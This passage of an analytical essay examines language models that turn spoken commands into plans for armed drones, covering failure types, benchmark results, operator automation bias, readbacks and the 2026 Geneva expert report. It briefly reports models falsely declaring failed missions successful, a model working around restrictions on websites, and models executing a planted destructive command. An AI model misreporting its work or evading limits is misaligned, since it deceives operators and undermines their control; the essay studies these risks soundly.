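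The usual answer is that a lieutenant, unlike a language model, shares the captain's training and can ask questions, refuse orders and be punished. These four differences are not equally important.

Shared training is a matter of degree. Freestone suggests that armies could train a model further on their own doctrine and jargon, which would make it more likely to interpret an order correctly but would require giving it access to more sensitive data. The model would still lack the lieutenant's experience with this particular captain, such as knowing that "the bridge" always means the one they crossed yesterday. A model can learn such a habit within a session but may lose it when the session ends. This difference will shrink if models learn to remember such habits permanently. However, Freestone advises the army not to use models that keep learning in use until better safeguards exist.

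Some of the drone systems already request confirmation from the operator when the model's confidence in an order is low. If engineers design a model to do this and the radio link works, it can question the operator as easily as a person can.

In the Irvine trials, models sometimes refused orders to fly far outside the permitted area but more often tried to comply, so a commander can't count on a refusal. A lieutenant who refuses to fire on an ambulance acts as someone personally bound by law, whereas a model refuses because of how its developer trained it, possibly with quite different situations in mind.

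Punishment is the clearest difference. Freestone argues that people can trust each other's words partly because a liar risks punishment, guilt and loss of face. A model risks none of these, and an army can't court-martial it, so it can't hold a rank or a place in the chain of command as a soldier does. Roff and Moyes make a similar objection to the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who wants an autonomous weapon to be subordinate to its commander as a soldier is. They say Corn doesn't explain how a machine that is neither a moral nor a legal agent could be subordinate in that sense.

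Roff has instead proposed a comparison with animals. Navies train marine mammals to find mines, and a handler who neglects the training can be held responsible for it. The comparison suits a weapon that the army itself has trained. But a company does most of a commercial model's training, for customers who mainly want help with emails and code. An officer could still be held responsible for selecting and testing the model, but that responsibility is more limited than a handler's.

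The lieutenant's own control over the attack answers the reply about subordinates better than any of the four differences. When a lieutenant carries out order B, a person looks at each vehicle and decides whether to fire, and that decision is itself human control. The captain's control may be loose, but the lieutenant's is close, and Roff and Moyes require human control at exactly that level. If a model and a drone take over the lieutenant's work, the captain gives the same order, but no person judges each target. So the comparison shows that the captain never had to supply all the control, not that control survives when the lieutenant is replaced.

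### A model that asks, refuses or guesses

How much control the operator keeps also depends on what the model does when an order is unclear. Suppose there is a road bridge and a railway bridge, and the operator who gives order B means the road bridge.

One model prompts the operator to specify which bridge they mean. This takes a few seconds and returns the choice to a person. Freestone adds that users who have to answer such questions gradually learn to give more precise orders. But the model prompts the operator only about ambiguities it detects. It may check which bridge the operator means, then set how far north to search without checking. Having just answered a sensible question, the operator may assume that the rest of the order was clear.

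A model may also refuse the order. If it reports that it can't tell which bridge the operator means, the operator can give a clearer order, so little is lost. If it refuses because its developer trained it not to help with attacks, rewording the order may not work, and the operator then can't get the outcome they want. No uncontrolled attack happens, but the developer's reasons have prevailed over the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers or lawmakers. They add that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and an army under attack is likely to disagree with a software company.

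A third model picks the road bridge without asking. This is the bridge the operator meant, so the drone does just what it would have done if the model had asked. The result alone shows no difference in control, but tracking does, because if the operator had meant the railway bridge, they would have said the same words and the drone would still have gone to the road bridge. The result matched the operator's intention by luck, much as the snow happened to be behind the wolves.

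A silent model can do better than chance if it uses evidence. It might choose the road bridge because the operator has been looking at it on the screen for ten minutes. It would then probably have chosen the railway bridge if the operator had been looking at that one instead. People usually understand each other this way, and it partly satisfies tracking. But the operator can't see whether the model used the evidence or chose the first bridge in the database.

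In a readback, the system restates the order as it understood it, and the operator confirms or corrects it before anything happens. This would let the operator see what the system had guessed. Freestone calls the procedure back briefing, because in military radio a plain readback only repeats the words. Repeating "the tree line north of the bridge" would expose a word that the software misheard but not a bridge that it misidentified. A map with the search area drawn on it would show the operator the eight numbers in a form they can judge. If the operator checks the map carefully and agrees, the boundary becomes a human choice. Experiments are needed to show how often operators notice a mistake at this point.

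### What plain language can add

The comparison so far has been unfair to language models in one respect, because a menu also involves interpretation by someone other than the operator. An engineer who puts "vehicle" in a list has already decided what the word will cover, and the operator can't object or add an exception.

Plain language lets a commander give more detailed orders than a menu would. A fuller version of order B might be: "Search the tree line from the road bridge to the stream. Hit army trucks, but nothing within 200 metres of the farmhouse, and leave any truck with people walking beside it. Come back by four." A menu might have fields for the area, the type of target and the time, but probably not for people walking beside a truck. The commander could also give a reason for the order, such as stopping ammunition from reaching the bridge. A capable model could then leave alone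 a truck that is driving away empty, which no list of target types would achieve. This should help with tracking, since it gives the system more of the commander's reasons to respond to. The written order would also help investigators work out later what the commander meant.

These advantages depend on the rest of the drone's system. The Purdue planner, for example, ignored any detail its engineers had provided no category for. If the perception software can't recognise people on foot beside a truck, the exception about them will have no effect either, though the commander may think it does. A menu at least shows which limits the system can accept.

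Menus have another advantage in that they can require a commander to state limits, for example by not proceeding until the duration field is filled in. Ordinary language allows a commander to state many limits but doesn't require any, and someone under fire is more likely to say order B than the fuller version above. Armies have long dealt with this by giving spoken orders a fixed format, such as the one Freestone describes, which runs from the situation and the mission to supplies and signals.

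The two approaches can work together. The commander speaks freely, the model uses the spoken order to fill in a form, and ordinary code blocks the launch until a person has confirmed a value for every mission parameter. The system would also list any spoken limit it couldn't enforce. This takes longer than launching at once, and Freestone acknowledges that such checks reduce speed and flexibility. For order A the extra time would be trivial, because there is almost nothing to fill in.

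### Is meaningful human control the right standard?

Some critics would say that all these safeguards aim at a kind of control people can't have. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (2018) gives three reasons to doubt that human control can be meaningful in practice: the limits of human thinking when people work with computers, the way algorithms reach decisions, and the speed at which autonomous systems act. A language-model layer seems to ease the first problem because it answers in sentences anyone can follow, but it may also make that problem worse. An operator may find it hard to doubt a fluent explanation of why the drone chose the road bridge, even though the explanation doesn't necessarily show how the software made that choice.

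If this criticism is right, adding more confirmation steps to order B would achieve little. Armies could conclude that they shouldn't give a machine orders like B where civilians live, and keep spoken commands for targets that a person has already picked. The criticism therefore doesn't imply that they should let the model decide.

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* raises a different objection, that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice and that the concept is of little use if it ignores how armed forces work. After examining military practice, the article concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. When Horowitz and Scharre offered their definition, they also left open whether the concept is the right one, and whether it adds a new rule to the law of war or only helps people follow the existing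 ones.

Doubts about the phrase "meaningful human control" have limited effect on the translation argument. Even a lawyer who considers only existing law has to ask who verified the target, and in order B the operator can't verify vehicles that nobody has found yet. Researchers who prefer to study military practice must still establish when "the tree line north of the bridge" became an area on a map, and who or what drew it.

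## How often do models misread an order, and can an operator catch it?

How much a readback helps depends on how often the model misreads orders and what share of those errors the operator catches. Researchers have run many trials of models that plan for drones, but they have rarely tested the operators who check the plans. The best evidence about these operators comes from people who had a few seconds to identify an aircraft.

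### Five kinds of misreading

A model may attach the operator's words to the wrong object. Given order B, it might send the drone to a combine harvester parked under the trees. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them fly drones towards targets such as a white car. In the failures examined, the model either did not recognise the target or reached it and never declared that it had arrived.

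In an error of scope, the model picks the right kind of object but includes too many or too few, or searches too large an area. In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology gave models 1,500 written tasks for simulated groups of drones. On many of the hardest tasks, the model completed most of the mission but missed a required drone or target. With order A, that could mean hitting one truck and leaving the other, which fails the commander but harms no bystander. Going too far is worse, for instance searching past the tree line into a farmyard. The checks listed in the paper mostly test whether a drone reached something it was supposed to reach, so they reveal little about visits that nobody asked for.

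Small words such as "not" and "unless" can reverse an order. Suppose the commander adds "unless there are people next to it" to order B. If the model drops those words, the drone may attack the trucks the commander wanted to spare. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture do not have steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models from different companies got it wrong. A wrong number alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the "not", missed the steam or miscounted.

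A model can also issue a command that does not exist. Crase, Pywell and Rosser (2025) report in *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* that early language models often did this when they wrote code to fly a drone. The error has become rare: Ramos Silva and Burke counted four such calls among 14,769 in their main tests on one of two simulators, and the software refused all four. This is the least dangerous of the five errors, because a program can recognise an unknown command without understanding the order.

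Finally, a plan can rest on outdated information. In the trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, the tool that moved the drone returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted the command, before the drone had arrived. The most common failure, seen in 20 trials, was that models sent the next command without checking where the drone was. They reported all 20 missions to the operator as successes. Moving targets make the problem worse. The most successful model in the trials by Park and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, typically took 3.5 seconds per decision. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 50 metres in that time.

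### Success rates in drone trials

The best model in one trial completed about a third of its missions, while the best in another completed all of them. The results differ largely because researchers set different tasks and count success differently. In some trials, the weakest models completed almost no missions.

Crase and colleagues, who work for Australia's defence science agency, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o simple orders in a simulator, such as climbing to 20 metres, flying 100 metres north and returning to land. The model could generally carry out these orders, but not consistently at the first attempt. In one failure, the drone climbed without stopping while the model treated every stage of the mission as complete. When given information about a failure, the model quickly rewrote its code and the next attempt often worked, but a drone that explodes on its target can make only one attempt.

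*α³-Bench* (2026) reports a success rate of 100 per cent on drone missions for several models but describes some of them as unstable. In the same tests, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a usable output 48 per cent of the time. A missing output is fairly safe in an armed drone because nothing happens, but it could endanger soldiers waiting for help.

Whole missions are harder. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) compares 22 models, and the strongest completed roughly a third of the missions. Some models stopped too early, some drifted aimlessly and some left objectives unmet. A model's skill at interpreting single images was a poor predictor of whether it would complete a mission, so an army couldn't rely on image-test scores to choose a model.

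The software around the model also affects the error rate. Zhang and colleagues ran the Chinese model Doubao 2 Pro in a general-purpose framework and then in one they had designed for drones, with separate steps for planning and verification. The share of tasks it passed rose from 31 to 58 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, improved only from 64 to 70 per cent. An error rate therefore describes a particular combination of model and software, and a vendor's figure for the model alone may not apply once it is built into a drone system. Even in the best overall run, the drones passed only 56 per cent of the tasks that involved assigning targets, the part of the test closest to order A.

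Park and colleagues also tested models as commanders, which received a single instruction and wrote separate orders for four other models, each flying one drone. Scout AI's demonstration used a similar chain. In the hardest task, the drones had to find three signs, read the numbers on them and enter the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts. The other commanders succeeded at most four times, and their drones often reached the right corridor by chance, without the correct sum in their orders.

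An attempt counted as a success if any of the four drones declared arrival near the right target, even if another drone made a wrong declaration. This rule is sensible for a search, but if the drones were armed, each wrong declaration could be a strike on the wrong object. The commanders' highest success rate, 93 per cent, therefore doesn't measure how often attacks would be correct.

| Trial | Models | Tasks | Completed | Typical failures |
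|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crase and colleagues | GPT-4o and several open models | Short simulated flights | No rate given; inconsistent at first attempt | A climb that never stopped |
| Ramos Silva and Burke | Eleven main configurations, plus others | 1,037 scored trials, nearly all simulated | 88% | Next command sent before arrival |
| Zhang and colleagues | Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek models | 1,500 simulated group tasks | 31–70% | One required drone or target missed |
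| *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* | 22 models | Whole missions | About a third, for the best model | Stopping early, drifting |
| Park and colleagues, one drone | Ten models | 80 simulated tasks, each flown twice | 0–64% | Target not recognised, arrival not declared |
| Park and colleagues, commander of four | The same ten | 30 simulated tasks | 3–93% | Drones badly divided, sum not worked out |

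None of these percentages measures how often a model misreads an order, because a model can understand the order and still fail by reacting too slowly, or pass by guessing the right corridor. Ramos Silva and Burke also traced many failures to their own software, including 16 to a defect that left parts of a route unflown.

Results on older models may not hold for current ones. On the sum of the three signs, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two best models each succeeded eight times. GPT-4o is older still. Older tests can still be relevant, though, because an army that has to approve a model before using it may be running last year's.

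### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, measured how dependable current models are on easy questions. They wrote 544 prompts, some with pictures, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

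Repetition alone explains much of the drop. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting four questions right in a row and a 54 per cent chance of getting 20 right. The 97 per cent figure doesn't carry over directly to military orders, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. A model might be right more often on ordinary orders and less often on orders shouted during an attack.

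The lower figure matters more for weapons because a commander gives many orders, seldom in exactly the same words, and can't take back a strike. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again and keep the better one. Control in Himmelreich's sense also requires that a small change of wording or circumstances not change the result, which the consistency score tests and an average does not.

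Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models, which it tested on interactive spatial puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the image, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57 per cent of the leading models' failures. Their clicks hit the intended points. The models misread even pictures that showed the results of their own actions, so a drone that photographs a target after a strike may not correct the error that led to the strike.

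*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that an army would gain little from having a second model check the first one's reading of images, because both may make the same mistakes. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the benchmark, all eight models tested had failed the same 16 per cent of its 2,876 items in all three runs.

These results suggest that a language model is better placed at the front end than in the other positions. A front end that receives only words and map data avoids errors in interpreting images, though the drone's recognition software will still make some. An onboard model that interprets the camera image is the most exposed to such errors.

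A model that understands a limit may still break it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Hostile input can also mislead models. In 13 of the failed trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, the model carried out a destructive command that the testers had planted.

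### How well people check a machine

People can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, occurred in 1988, when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

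Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

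Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The modelled chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with a little experience and 22 per cent for the most familiar. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got them all right. Switching was not always a mistake, since half the advice was correct. But the familiarity results suggest that a short introduction to a new system could leave operators more trusting than no introduction.

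Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment, who were also young and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent.

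Those shares seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, which makes the problem look smaller. In the paper's separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, the chance of following the AI into an error was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures are more useful for assessing a safeguard, because the operator's check matters only when the AI is wrong.

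The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about as many as 236 people would have had with any AI advice in the easier half of the test. Many of the cadets must already have given the right answer, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

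The cadets' better result is encouraging, and military training may explain some of it. But the public had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers from a single academy. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. This is reasonable, but it means that a good test record makes operators less likely to question the system when it fails.

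These experiments apply least directly to order B. Each participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. The operator who gives order A has done something similar by picking the two trucks. The operator who gives order B has never drawn the search area and first sees a definite boundary when the system proposes one. The operator can compare that boundary only with a rough idea of what "north of the bridge" meant.

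The machine's advice in the experiment was also wrong half the time, far more often than any army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a hundred correct plans may therefore do worse than the cadets did.

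### Has anyone tested a readback?

The drone trials scored the machines' performance but didn't measure whether an operator would notice a wrong plan. Ramos Silva and Burke tested a confirmation step, but their server sent the confirmation code to the model. A direct test would show operators both faithful and altered versions of their own orders and count how many altered ones they approved. No public test of this kind seems to exist for an armed drone, so any estimate of the share of misread orders that operators would catch is a guess.

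Crase and colleagues propose running each plan in a simulator on the ground-station laptop before sending it to the real drone, including plans for new orders given mid-flight. This would have exposed the drone that never stopped climbing. A plan for the wrong bridge would look like a normal flight, so only a person who watched the simulation and remembered which bridge they meant would catch the mistake. For errors like this, the simulation serves only as a visual readback, showing the operator how the model interpreted the order.

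How much a readback can reveal depends on the error and on what the screen shows.

| Error | What the operator would need to see | What ordinary software can catch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A current picture of the object and its place on the map | A position that doesn't match the operator's mark |
| Wrong scope | The search area on a map and the number of attacks | An area outside the permitted zone |
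| Missed "not" or "unless" | A list of the exceptions in the plan | Very little, if exceptions have no field of their own |
| Non-existent command | Nothing | Every case |
| Outdated context | The age of each picture and position | Information older than a fixed limit |

An exception that the model misses is especially hard to catch because the operator has to notice something absent. If the screen shows the right tree line and the right trucks, the plan looks complete, and the operator may fill in the missing "unless" from memory without realising that the drone's instructions don't include it.

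According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage critically with a result and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An interface could ask the operator to tap the bridge on a map before it displays the model's choice, and ordinary software could then compare the two. This would add a few seconds, but the operator would have their own answer, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did.

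### Six wrong plans or twelve

A sum with invented figures shows how the two rates combine. Suppose a unit gives 500 orders and the model misreads 4 per cent of them, which is 20. If the operator catches 70 per cent of the misread orders, 14 go no further and 6 wrong plans go through. If the operator catches 40 per cent, 12 go through. In general:

wrong plans that go through = orders × share misread × (1 − share caught)

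A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong plans that go through. Suppose a new version misreads only 2 per cent of the 500 orders, or 10. If the operator relaxes and catches 40 per cent of these instead of 70, 6 wrong plans still go through, as many as before. But a large enough improvement helps whatever the operator does. If the model misreads only 0.4 per cent of the orders, or 2, at most 2 wrong plans can go through.

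The operator will probably catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. If the error rate falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the number of wrong plans drops from one in 25 to one in 250, and an operator may finish a shift without seeing any. The remaining errors are also likely to be less obvious, because engineers will have fixed the ones everybody noticed.

False alarms add to this. Suppose the operator wrongly questions 5 per cent of the correct plans. If 20 of 500 orders are misread, that makes 24 false alarms alongside the 14 real catches, so more than a third of the operator's doubts are justified. If only two are misread, there are about 25 false alarms and at most two real catches. The operator learns that questioning a plan nearly always wastes time, and there may be no time to spare under fire.

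More drones usually mean more orders and less time to check each one. If one person checks 500 orders in ten hours, each gets 72 seconds. At 5,000 orders, each gets about seven seconds. That is roughly how long the participants had for a single aircraft, and about as long as the operator of a fast Ukrainian attack drone may have to confirm a target. Longer checks would catch some of the errors that short ones miss, but they would also limit how many drones one person can command, and armies want spoken orders largely to raise that number.

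Counting orders can also understate the harm. If the model draws the wrong boundary for order B and ten drones share the search, one error missed by the operator may lead to ten attacks in the wrong place.

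## What do the Geneva talks and US policy require?

A limit on the number of attacks, or a map that shows the operator where the drones will search, protects people only if it is required. That requirement could come from the report that government experts negotiated in Geneva or from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The report is not binding. The US armed forces must follow the directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

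### The experts' report

The expert group under the CCW adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Governments had asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument, so the elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to good practice.

The group's chair, In den Bosch, called the outcome a "monumental result" when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and confirm that international humanitarian law applies to it. They require control and human judgement, with measures for exercising both. They also cover risks over a weapon's whole life and responsibility for what it does.

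The elements on risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A commercial language model makes this requirement harder to meet, because the exact wording of an order is one of those circumstances. An army would need to know in advance which changes in wording alter the search area.

The army would probably have to find out by testing. On the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that, in its view, nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A company is most likely to keep these details of its model secret.

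### A description based on capability

Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and the technology that operates together with it. The whole must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, without its human operator stepping in. India, Japan and Singapore had wanted a definition with all three verbs, and the adopted text includes them.

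Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the way the system engages its target. The group had considered descriptions based on a system's purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

A company therefore can't avoid the description by selling an armed drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. Aiming only at vehicles probably doesn't avoid it either, since an explosion that destroys a truck can kill the driver.

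An approval step may also not be enough to keep a drone outside paragraph 25. If a drone normally shows each vehicle to its operator and waits for approval, but has a setting that lets it attack without waiting, the paragraph probably covers it even while the setting is off, because the drone is still capable of attacking without intervention. The paragraph would probably also cover Ukraine's Hornet if, as The Insider reports, the drone picks a target by itself after losing contact. To stay outside the description, a drone would need software that makes an unapproved attack impossible.

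### Is the language model part of the weapon?

One part of a drone system that takes spoken orders may be a model in a distant data centre. Whether that model counts as part of the weapon depends on how closely connected a part has to be.

The previous winter's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. Legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the old and new wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The old wording suggested that a part belonged to the system only if the weapon could not operate without it. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be part of the system.

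The adopted wording requires only that the parts operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that it means the same as the earlier wording and avoids terms that governments might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors and computers, one machine may detect a possible target, another may confirm it and a third may attack it. Different machines may do these jobs in the next attack, so it may not be possible to list the weapon's parts in advance.

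The new wording easily covers a model that works during the flight, whether it plans and sends the drone new commands or runs on board and interprets the drone's pictures. Either model operates together with the warhead in any ordinary sense, even if other customers are using the same model to write letters.

A front end is harder to classify because it finishes its work before the drone takes off. Under the old wording, an army could have compared it to the weather station, since the drone would fly just as well on a typed plan. The comparison fits order A, where the model only copies two positions. In order B, the model may set how far the search extends and what counts as a vehicle, and the drone can't start identifying targets without those values. A front end that handles such orders is probably a component under the adopted text, though a government could argue that it no longer operates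 "together" with a drone already in the air.

If the language model is classed as outside the weapon system, an army could show that the drone carries out correct plans perfectly without ever testing whether the model misreads the spoken orders it turns into plans. If the model is classed as part of the system, the army may have to submit a general-purpose commercial product to a legal review of weapons. Sari raises this possibility for any asset that can contribute to an attack, but finds it unclear whether governments intended the reviews to reach that far.

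### Two marked trucks and any vehicles

Paragraph 25 also distinguishes between a "specific group of targets" and a set of potential targets or their characteristics. In den Bosch explained that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine a specific group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

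Order A, "hit the two trucks I marked on the map", names a specific group. The operator chose both trucks before the drone took off. Order B, "search the tree line north of the bridge and hit any vehicles you find", names a category, and at launch nobody may know whether any vehicles are there. If the operator had instead watched six army trucks drive into the trees and told the drone to hit those six, the order would name a specific group. The drone would still have to find the trucks under the branches, but a person would have chosen them.

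Scout AI's order to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield is less clear. If the commander had seen the truck, the colour and distance only helped the software find a target that a person had already chosen. If the commander only expected a blue truck to be there, the colour and distance were characteristics for the software to match. The commander could use the same words in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what the commander had seen as well as what the order said.

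The emphasis on capability also causes a problem. Much of the appeal of a language-model layer is that one drone can accept both orders. If the description depends on what a system can do, a drone that can carry out order B may be an autonomous weapon even on a day when it receives only order A. In den Bosch's explanation supports this reading, since he said that any system with the capability is included when somebody uses it. But the sentence about specific groups would then have very little effect on flexible drones, and he also asked governments to read the paragraph's sentences consistently.

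Avoiding this legal problem through engineering would be easier than solving it. Engineers could build a mode in which ordinary code rejects every target the operator hasn't marked, and make it impossible to leave that mode after take-off. An army would then have a good argument that the drone, as configured for that flight, couldn't have carried out order B.

### "Control and human judgment"

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final week, the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment", and he used the new order when he presented the adopted report. Several governments had argued about the word order because it affects whether "human" applies to control as well as to judgement.

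The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that week, records their reasons. Israel said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, suggests someone who supervises the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission, set its limits and decide to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one kind of control an army may need. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words.

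The drone trials give the British point some support. In the Irvine simulations, a geofence in ordinary code stopped the models every time they tried to leave the permitted area, without human intervention. But the geofence worked because engineers had set the boundary in advance and the model couldn't move it. An army that counted a model's own caution as "control" would be relying on the part of the system that had failed.

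The delegates also disagreed about how long control has to last. One proposal would have required that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds. The objection is strong for air defence but weaker for order B, because a drone may search a tree line for many minutes, long enough for a person to look at a picture of each vehicle. The usual obstacle is a jammed radio link, but an army can decide that a drone without a link must not attack.

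The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between the two. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The Red Cross shared New Zealand's concern that a person might only determine that an attack would be lawful, with nothing to ensure that it was then carried out lawfully.

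The Red Cross test gives clear results for the two orders. With order A, the operator knows where the explosions will be and can check what is beside the trucks. With order B, an operator who has never seen the search area can't tell whether it includes a farmyard. A map showing the area's boundary would help, even if nobody could recall the drone afterwards.

Canada understood that control could be direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack. Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural". Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of use. A government that reads the text as Turkey does could let a drone carry out order B with nobody watching, as long as people had judged the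 likely effects beforehand and set suitable limits. Article 36's original demand for meaningful human control was stricter because it would have required a person for each new attack that needed fresh consideration.

### Limits on the mission

The quality of those limits therefore matters. The draft that delegates debated in the final week listed control measures covering the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, but it gave no numbers for any of them. The Red Cross pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, and argued that every measure should be compulsory because the list was already so general. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

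Two details that the Red Cross wanted back in the text would have affected order B directly.

The first was a restriction to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A farmer's pickup is a military target only while it is being used for a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers. The Red Cross argued that a weapon limited to targets like tanks is much less likely to hit something the law protects at that moment. Under this restriction, an operator could no longer order a drone to attack "any vehicles". The order would have to name kinds of military vehicle, and the perception software would have to recognise them reliably.

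The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted to restore the text's mention of the number of engagements. The Red Cross replied to the suggestion that this merely repeated the reference to the scale of an operation. A number is easier to program than a scale because a counter shared by all the drones can enforce it, whereas someone would have to decide what limit "limited scale" sets.

### Who may change the plan in flight?

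Human Rights Watch also urged diplomats to keep a draft measure under which only a human could change a system's target and mission parameters. In its statement on the last day, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d), on the same subject, to allow autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters that a human had already authorised.

On this reading, a language model may do a great deal of replanning. It may send the drone around a jammer, search the northern half of the area before the southern half, or give a lost drone's sector to a neighbouring drone. It must not extend the search by 300 metres because the tree line was empty, or add trailers to the list of targets. A planner that keeps searching after the time limit has also changed a parameter, even if it never issued a command to change it. Language models track time poorly, so ordinary code would have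 to end the mission.

Order B shows a gap in such a rule, which bans changes to the parameters on the assumption that a person set them. If the model turned "north of the bridge" into a boundary before take-off, it could draw another during the flight that fits the operator's words equally well, and the operator would have authorised either both boundaries or neither. Turkey's phrase about parameters "previously authorized by a human being" makes sense only if a person has seen and confirmed the actual values.

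A readback could supply this if ordinary software then stored the confirmed values where the model couldn't alter them. Any larger area would need another confirmation. If jamming prevented that, the drones would have to stay within the old limits or return. The known wording of the measures doesn't require a readback, but without one an army would find it hard to show that a human had set the parameters of order B.

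### Late changes

Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that the agreed text was well below its expectations. It complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the remaining text a solid basis for negotiations, and Turkey had called it a "significant achievement".

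One change concerned which law applies. An August version referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch welcomed this wording because it also covered human rights law, and Panama and Bangladesh supported it. Israel feared that it would bring in obligations from other areas of law. The United States proposed a different phrase, which Britain and Canada supported, and Britain suggested a sentence about the rules of international law "applicable in armed conflict". In den Bosch described the adopted report in nearly the same words.

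This matters less for a strike on two trucks in a war than for similar drones used outside war. Police officers or border guards could also give a drone spoken orders, and human rights law sets much stricter limits on killing outside an armed conflict. The CCW deals mainly with weapons in war, which is a reason for the narrower phrase, but a future agreement might therefore leave out police and border uses.

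### Why states disagreed about a treaty

Russia opposed new rules, arguing that existing law already applies in full to weapons with AI. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A state could then decide that an officer who approves a general mission plan is in control of every attack that follows.

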